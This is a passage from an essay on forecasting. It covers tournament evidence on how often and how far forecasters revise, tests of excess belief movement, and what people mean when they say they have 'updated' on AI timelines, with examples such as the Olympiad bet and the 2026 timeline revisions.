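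### What the tournament found

The tournament can show whether people who revise often and modestly are more accurate, though not whether the word "update" makes errors easier to admit. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 forecasters who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The study covered 481 questions, typically open for about three months. The researchers measured each person's habits of revision on a random half of their questions and their accuracy on the other half, so luck on particular questions could not create a link between the two.

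The project used a Brier score equal to twice the squared gap between forecast and outcome. It runs from 0 to 2, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. The project scored each forecaster's current forecast every day and averaged the daily scores, so missing some news hurt a forecaster's score for as long as the forecast stayed out of date.

Atanasov and colleagues divided the forecasters at the median frequency, 1.6 forecasts per question, and at the median step size, 19 points. In the table, calibration error measures how far stated probabilities were from the rate at which events happened, and discrimination measures how well forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't.

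| Revisions | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
| Large, frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

Both habits were stable traits associated with accuracy. People who took small steps on one half of their questions usually took them on the other half too. About a fifth of forecasts repeated the forecaster's previous number exactly, and doing this was associated with slightly worse scores.

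Superforecasters also updated often and in small steps. After earning the title, they made 5.1 forecasts per question with an average step of 11 points, compared with 2.0 forecasts and 20 points in the main sample. The comparison is confounded because superforecasters had all received training and worked in teams. They may also have spent more time near 0 and 100%, where a few points can represent a lot of evidence. Among superforecasters, those with smaller steps still scored better, but the link between update frequency and accuracy was too weak to distinguish from chance.

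### Good first estimates

Small steps and frequent revisions reflect different strengths. Forecasters who took small steps were ahead from their first forecast on a question, but their lead had shrunk by the last one. Frequent revisers began no better than anyone else but finished well ahead. They also logged in more often, clicked on more news links and knew more about politics. The forecasters who took small steps did better on tests of reasoning but showed no sign of working harder. The simplest explanation for their small steps is that their first forecasts were good and needed less correction.

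*Superforecasting* describes how people find such a number. The tournament asked whether French or Swiss investigators would find elevated levels of polonium in the exhumed body of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. In a passage quoted by Commoncog, Tetlock reasons that the chance must be at least 20%, because courts allow an exhumation only when there is real suspicion, and at most 80%, because stronger evidence would have come out before the burial. He starts at the midpoint, 50%. A superforecaster named Bill Flack considers the particular ways the answer could be yes only after this step, including the possibility that someone contaminated the body later to frame Israel. A forecaster who began with Israel's possible motive for poisoning Arafat might have started much higher and then had to make a large correction.

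Atanasov and colleagues shrank every forecaster's steps in the real forecasts, which should have improved scores if small steps were useful in themselves. In their example, an imaginary forecaster gives a 25% chance that Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by May 2020, then goes up to 45% and down to 9%. Cutting both steps by 30% changes the second forecast to 39% and the third to 14%. Assad stayed in power, so the final forecast of 14% would have been less accurate than the original 9%.

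The real forecasts showed the same pattern on average. Shrinking the steps made the final forecasts up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% made them 0.3% better. About 65% of forecasters would have been more accurate with larger steps, and 25% with smaller ones. Even the people who already took small steps would have done slightly better with bigger ones. Atanasov and colleagues therefore warn that telling forecasters to take small steps would probably not make them more accurate. They note that the results may not apply to fields such as drug trials, where news arrives in a few large pieces.

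The project tested the effect of training by randomly assigning about half its participants each season to a session of roughly an hour. The training taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, combine conflicting sources and revise in response to news. In Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov gives the example of two polls with different leaders. Most people believe the one they like, but the training taught participants to average the two. Trained forecasters were 8% to 10% more accurate over the season. Their average step was 19 points, compared with 22 for untrained forecasters, although the materials never told them to take smaller steps. They also revised about 15% more often, though that difference could be due to chance.

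Atanasov and colleagues attribute 29% of the training's benefit to the smaller steps, with a margin of error from 9% to 55%. This estimate assumes that smaller steps improve accuracy, but the experiment randomised the training, not the size of the steps. Better first forecasts would also improve accuracy and reduce the need for large revisions, and the simulation favours that explanation. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* says that all the commandments describe behaviour "experimentally demonstrated" to improve accuracy. The trial is good evidence for the hour of training as a whole, but it didn't test the fourth commandment separately.

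### How much movement is too much?

Nobody knows the right probability for a geopolitical question, so researchers can't compare each revision with the correct one. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) developed a test that doesn't require this comparison. Augenblick and other colleagues later applied it to betting and share options. The test measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). For a Bayesian, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty. If the person eventually learns the answer, uncertainty falls to zero, so expected movement over the whole period equals the initial p(1 − p).

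Suppose someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will be heads. The four possible results are equally likely, so the person's credence starts at 1/4, and the initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16.

| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
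| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, as it should be. If the person overreacted to a first head and raised their estimate to 70%, the average would be 48% too high. If they raised it only to 40%, the average would be 8% too low.

A single record can show that a forecaster's credence moves too much. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement (the sum of squared changes) above about 2.07. Thirteen swings between 30% and 70% exceed that limit. Showing that a forecaster moves too little takes many records, because someone whose credence hardly moves in one record may simply have seen no surprising news.

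The economists applied the test to 3,408 of the project's forecasters and 291 events. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Random noise in people's answers also adds movement, but to explain the whole excess it would need a standard deviation of about 13 points around a forecast of 50%, which is very large. The excess also tended to persist in the same people. Among those who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first and second halves of the year had a correlation of 0.71.

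This result and the simulation seem to contradict each other, since one suggests too much movement and the other suggests that steps were slightly too small. A difference in samples doesn't explain this, because Atanasov and colleagues also found excess movement when they ran a version of the movement test on their own 515 forecasters. Nearly all of the excess came from people who took large steps.

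The two analyses measure different things. Rescaling every step changes the last forecast but not the first, so the simulation tests whether the net change was large enough. The movement test also counts steps that the forecaster later reverses. Suppose one forecaster goes from 50% to 70%, back to 50% and up to 70% again, while another goes straight to 70%. The first has three times as much movement, but enlarging the steps by 30% takes both to 76%. Forecasters can therefore move back and forth too much and still end up too close to where they started. That would fit the card experiments, in which people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, if most daily news is weak but adds up to strong evidence over three months.

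Overconfident first forecasts can add to the excess. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to events that happen 70% of the time, and never revises. The initial uncertainty is 0.09, but the average squared jump when the answer arrives is 0.25, so this person fails the test without having reacted to any news. Such jumps don't explain all of the excess, because when Augenblick and Rabin left out the final move to the known answer, the relative excess rose from 20% to 32%.

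Passing the test on average doesn't prove that beliefs are rational either. On the betting exchange Betfair, prices for nearly 300,000 sports contests moved only 4.6% too much overall, and 1.2% once the economists removed very small trades. But opposite errors early and late in a game, like those in the later study of sports betting, can cancel out. The baseball site Fangraphs uses a computer program to calculate each team's chance of winning from past games in a similar position, and its figures moved about 7% too little. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that the program may rely on patterns from years when the game was different, or stop using details of the current game that it had used earlier.

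### When a forecast should drift

A forecast that creeps in the same direction month after month also looks suspicious. Yudkowsky has mocked people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", and holds that a better Bayesian would have jumped ahead years before. In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Gregory Lewis replies that this criticism is often mistaken. Under conservation of expected evidence, a likely small fall can balance an unlikely large rise, as it did for the woman awaiting her mammogram result.

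The most common case is a question about whether something will happen by a certain date. Suppose a president has a 3% chance of leaving office in any given month, and the question is whether this will happen within ten months. The chance of staying in office for all ten is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so the first forecast should be 26%. If the president stays, the forecast should fall to 24% after one month, 14% after five, and 3% with one month left. The forecaster can predict that next month's forecast will probably be lower, but has no reason to lower it in advance, because in the first month a 97% chance of falling by 2.3 points exactly balances a 3% chance of rising by 74 points.

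If the president stays in office, the total movement is only about 0.007, compared with an initial uncertainty of 0.19. Judged on this question alone, the forecaster seems to update far too little. Over many such questions, the larger movements when a president does leave make up the difference.

Timing was relevant to 92% of the tournament's questions, and on most of those the event never happened. Forecasters who regularly lowered their probabilities as the deadline approached would have made small, frequent revisions and scored well. Atanasov and colleagues therefore analyzed these questions separately from the others. On the others, where the passage of time helps forecasters less, the link between small steps and accuracy was about a third as strong and no longer statistically clear, although only 165 forecasters had answered enough of them. The link between frequent revision and accuracy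 held up better.

Drift can also be rational without a deadline. In Lewis's example, a forecaster in January 2022 gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as French president. If Macron is the favourite, the next piece of news is more likely to be good for him than bad. Good news might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news lower it to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the expected forecast is still 60%, but a run of good news would produce a steady climb. The direction in which a forecast tends to drift also depends on how the evidence arrives. A 60% forecast that something will happen by a deadline will usually fall in a quiet month, even though the event is more likely than not.

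For the same reason, the crowd's movement towards a forecaster's view is poor evidence of skill. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the crowd correctly says 90%, while an overconfident forecaster says 99%. Nine of the events happen, so nine times the crowd drifts up towards the forecaster, who seems to have been ahead of it. But the tenth event doesn't happen, and the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.196, worse than the crowd's 0.180.

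Lewis recommends checking calibration at each stage to tell rational drift from sluggishness. Events that a forecaster puts at 80% should happen about 80% of the time, whether the forecast was the first or the fifth. If the first forecasts are well calibrated but later ones are increasingly underconfident, the forecaster is reacting too slowly. This requires many resolved questions, because either rational drift or sluggishness could produce a single steady slide.

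## What are people doing when they say they have "updated" on AI?

In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, was two to three years away. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told the Wall Street Journal, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. In November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called a recent speed-up in AI progress "a big update to our timelines", meaning their forecasts of when AI will reach certain levels of ability. People who follow these debates also award "Bayes points" to anyone whose views made the news less surprising.

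LessWrong's glossary defines a belief update as what people do to their "beliefs, opinions and cognitive structure" when new evidence arrives, which covers almost any change of mind. Hassabis did change his forecast. In June he had said three to five years, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). That range ran from mid-2029 to mid-2031, and the October range runs from late 2028 to late 2029. But he attached no probability to either range, so nobody can work out how strong he thought the new evidence was.

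### The Olympiad bet

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano put numbers on an update years in advance. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano took as exactly 16%.

The bet was for credit, not money. Suppose an observer gives the two men's opinions equal weight, then multiplies each weight by the probability that man gave to what happened. Gold would favour Yudkowsky by 16 to 8, or one bit, and no gold would favour Christiano by 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit. By his own credences, each man could expect to gain only about a twentieth of a bit, so one such bet was unlikely to settle much.

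Christiano also estimated what gold would tell him about the world. It might raise his credence in transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, from 25% to 40%. He didn't give the matching fall, but conservation of expected evidence fixes it. If x is his credence after no gold, then

0.25 = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × x

and x is 23.7%. The same sum works for his credence in a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's abilities, which he thought gold might raise from 30% to 50%.

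| | Gold by 2025 | No gold |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's probability | 8% | 92% |
| Yudkowsky's probability | 16% | 84% |
| Credit | 1 bit to Yudkowsky | 0.13 bits to Christiano |
| Christiano on transformative AI by 2040 (25% before) | 40% | 23.7% |
| Christiano on a hard takeoff (30% before) | 50% | 28.3% |

One commenter called doubling Yudkowsky's weight "far too strong", because neither man had put much effort into the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano partly agreed. He replied that the 2-to-1 ratio was correct for comparing the two numbers, but that each number came from a few hours' thought. Observers want to know whose general picture of AI is right, and the bet was imperfect evidence of that. Christiano moved the advice about weights to a footnote.

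In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. The models failed on the sixth, which was the hardest by his definition. He had given 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of the four contests, but Yudkowsky never gave a probability for that, so there was no credit to award. A commenter who had posted 30% for gold, citing only intuition, earned 1.9 bits against Christiano, almost twice as much as Yudkowsky. That supports the objection, because a lucky guess can earn more credit than a considered view.

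Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal revealed little about what AI could do. On a difficulty scale devised by the US team's coach, the five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. One Google system had already solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad, and another had solved one rated 30 in May 2025. The advance was in reliability, since the models had a single submission and produced five proofs with no gaps.

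Both men had committed to their numbers in 2022, so this argument doesn't affect the credit, but it does affect when Christiano's credence should have moved. Someone who had planned to go from 25% to 40% in response to a gold medal should have made much of that change as the earlier results came in, leaving only a small update for the day of the announcement. People who made a big update in July 2025 either hadn't followed those results or hadn't used them.

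### Credit without scores

Most claims to Bayes points lack the Olympiad bet's deadline and probabilities. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) compares such claims to those of a pundit who keeps warning of a recession, never says when, and takes credit each time the market falls. To earn a track record, people must publish forecasts in advance, with probabilities and in terms clear enough to settle, and make enough of them to rule out luck. Jotto999 was criticizing Yudkowsky, who had mocked predictable updaters over a question about a weak form of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus. Jotto999 praises him for betting but objects that he published no forecasts to compare with theirs.

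Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, replied that Yudkowsky was claiming better judgement about AI, not a better record. Kokotajlo thought the mockery was rude but correct. The crowd had moved sharply after DeepMind released Gato, a single system that could handle language and play games, although Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied" in the post. Kokotajlo agreed that outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over himself or Yudkowsky.

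David Johnston, one of the forecasters on that question, explained the jump differently. Johnston had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and games in one system, even if it was technically possible. After Gato removed that doubt, Johnston changed the forecast from 2034 to 2026. On this account, the news was evidence about researchers' priorities more than about the power of their methods. Critics can't tell whether a large revision was late unless they know which hypotheses the forecaster was weighing.

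Yudkowsky had also claimed that he did better than the economist Robin Hanson in an old debate about whether a small group could suddenly take over the world with AI. In the same thread, Christiano judged that Yudkowsky had done better on how fast AI would advance and how general its methods would be, but thought the rise of billion-dollar projects counted against Yudkowsky's picture of a small team. Zack Davis pointed out that Hanson had clearly been wrong to expect AI to use Cyc, a database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. But Davis also warned that people can easily convince themselves afterwards that events were less surprising on their own view.

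Someone's old arguments are still evidence of how well they reason, but readers need to know how a critic selected them. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* lists several of Yudkowsky's alleged mistakes, and its author later conceded that the post should have explained how it arrived at those examples, because their selection affects how much readers should update on them.

### Vague hypotheses and repeated evidence

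Calculating a likelihood ratio requires knowing what each hypothesis predicts. Max H, in *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, argues that people who "update" on AI news often skip this step. It is easy to imagine a woman with cancer and a woman without it and ask how often each would test positive, but much harder to imagine another person's theory of AI being true in enough detail to say how probable a particular result would be. Someone with no hypothesis more specific than "I don't know" isn't ready to use Bayes' rule.

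Max H's second complaint is that people count the same surprise repeatedly. Suppose one theory gave a 20% chance that training on human ratings would make language models behave as their developers want, and a rival theory gave 80%. The method's success favours the rival by 4 to 1. Researchers then find that a cheaper form of training also works. If both theories gave this a 90% chance once the first method had worked, the second result favours neither theory. Someone who starts at even odds and counts it as another 4 to 1 will give the rival 94% instead of 80%, and will go higher with every new paper on controlling models.

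Max H wrote the post partly in response to people who complained that others had "failed to update" on AI. He suggests that they instead name the observation, the forecast it favours and the forecast it counts against. One commenter replied that thinking clearly about anything requires clear hypotheses. That seems right, but asking for a likelihood ratio is still useful because it quickly exposes a vague hypothesis.

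### Changes of mind that people can foresee

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these figures implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI arrived. He saw a problem with this, because he expected to be far more worried when he actually faced a machine that could outperform people at science and strategy. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

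Under conservation of expected evidence, a person's current credence must equal the probability-weighted average of their possible future credences. This limits how likely they can consistently think it is that they will become more worried. Suppose their credence is now p, and r is the probability that it will ever reach some higher value q. The cases where it reaches q contribute at least r × q to the average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. So p must be at least r × q, and r can be at most p/q. A person at 1% should give themselves at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%.

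Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 18%, thinks it 80% likely that the next generation of AI will be alarmingly capable, and would move to 50% on seeing such a system. They have broken the rule, because the bound allows at most an 18/50, or 36%, chance of reaching 50%. Their credence should already be at least 40%, which is 80% of 50%. Carlsmith thinks this happens because people accept a forecast intellectually but don't feel its force until they see what it predicted. His own gut feeling that he might live in a simulation grew when researchers put 25 AI characters in a simulated town, although he had fully expected such experiments.

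People can sometimes reasonably expect to become more worried, as Lewis showed for forecasts in general. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a boater thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The boater therefore expects, with 80% probability, to find no sign and raise the estimated risk of death to 10%, which is exactly what the bound allows. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe can likewise expect to become a little more worried.

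Outside such cases, a steady trend in someone's beliefs suggests a mistake, but they may be updating too far rather than too slowly. A commenter on *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes a person who learns that one colleague after another has come to believe something, but doesn't learn why. If the colleagues are all responding to the same evidence, the person may update too far, and should then move back instead of jumping ahead to where the trend seems to lead.

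Carlsmith adds that nobody should keep a new estimate low just to match a careless old one. It is better to admit the mistake. But then "I updated" is misleading, because the person is correcting a prior that was wrong when they stated it, not responding to strong new evidence.

In *Against learning from dramatic events*, Alexander (2024) applies the same principle to disasters. He expects terrorists to detonate a nuclear weapon once every century or two. If they destroyed a city tomorrow, he would like to think he wouldn't change any of his beliefs and would recommend the same precautions as before.

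Strictly, that is correct only for someone who already knows the rate. Suppose a person thinks rates of one attack per century and one per two centuries are equally likely, which averages to 0.75% a year. An attack within the year would favour the higher rate by 2 to 1 and raise the average only to 0.83%, which supports Alexander's point. But if the person thought yearly rates of 10% and 0.1% were equally likely, one attack would nearly double the average, from 5% to 9.9%. Accidents involving advanced AI are more like the second case, because there is no long record to estimate their rate from. A dramatic event can therefore justify a substantial update even for someone who had thought of it beforehand.

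### A model with visible assumptions

Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, took the opposite approach to informal updating. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used a formula with few inputs. As Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, the basic version treats each year since the field began in 1956 as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. If f is the chance assigned to the first year, then after n years without success the chance for the next year is

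1 / (1/f + n)

The forecaster starts as if they had seen one success in 1/f trials, and each further failure adds one to the denominator.

Suppose f is 1 in 300. By the end of 2020 there had been 65 unsuccessful years, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 365, or 0.27%. The chances of failure for each year from 2021 to 2036 multiply to 364/380, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 4.2%. That chance rises to 8.9% if f is 1 in 100 and falls to 1.5% if f is 1 in 1,000. The result depends far more on the first guess than on the 65 years of data. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless for this reason, arguing that nobody can identify a "first trial", let alone give it a sensible probability.

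The full report also counted trials by the number of researchers and the amount of computing power, both of which can grow much faster than the number of calendar years. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was about 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

Those figures are now of historical interest. The yearly version counts anything short of AGI as a failure, including a gold medal at the Olympiad. Five more years without AGI would have lowered the 4.2% to 2.9% by the end of 2025, even though AI was improving rapidly. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a higher standard than Davidson's, which was to match people at virtually any mental task for no more than a person would cost. They also cite a newer model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence within about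 a year if AI can speed up its own progress through software alone. The old model's great advantage is that anyone can see what it leaves out, which they can't do with an unexplained "big update".

### The revisions of 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes both its forecasts and its reasons for changing them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure later raised to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the forecasts slightly earlier again.

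The large change came in November, after the evaluation group METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that the use of AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all of them expect it in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

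Part of this was strict Bayesian updating. The group kept only the simulated futures from its model that matched METR's estimate, which moved the median date for AI that could replace researchers to February 2027. But the model had given such a result less than a 4% chance, which was also a reason to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues therefore looked for flaws in it, much as Gelman and Shalizi recommend, and tried five simpler methods, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. These dates agree fairly well, but two of the methods use the same self-reports of how much AI helps staff, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence.

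METR's figure is a rough estimate, and the group had thought the result very unlikely, so the base rate still matters, as it does in the taxi problem. If METR were ten times as likely to report such a figure when the speed-up was real than when it was not, a credence of 4% would rise only to 29%. Reaching even odds would take a likelihood ratio of 24. The group had other evidence and may well be right, but filtering the model on 1.7 gives the estimate more weight than METR's own wide range supports.

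Other forecasters had also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions in October and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a famous one by the end of 2027 at 7%, and had also predicted that the score on the FrontierMath benchmark would be 32% by the end of 2026. It had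 reached 94% by September.

So many errors in one direction show that people's expectations were too low, but not necessarily that they updated badly. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so the forecasts that depended on it were all too low. If a well-calibrated forecaster had given the faster trend a 30% chance, this would happen in three such periods out of ten. There are therefore far fewer independent tests than there are predictions.

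Some of the errors look like mistakes in reasoning. Todd hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, and he says his forecasts improved after he corrected this in late 2025. The direction of the errors also depends on which forecasts people collect. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows the most prominent predictions. Four of the five it had settled by August were too optimistic about AI, including claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth prediction, of the Olympiad gold, came true.

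Successive forecasts from the same people are better evidence of how they update. If they still predict progress that is too slow after each revision, across many separate questions, they are probably underreacting. The AI Futures Project's three revisions in 2026 all moved towards earlier dates, but three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way.
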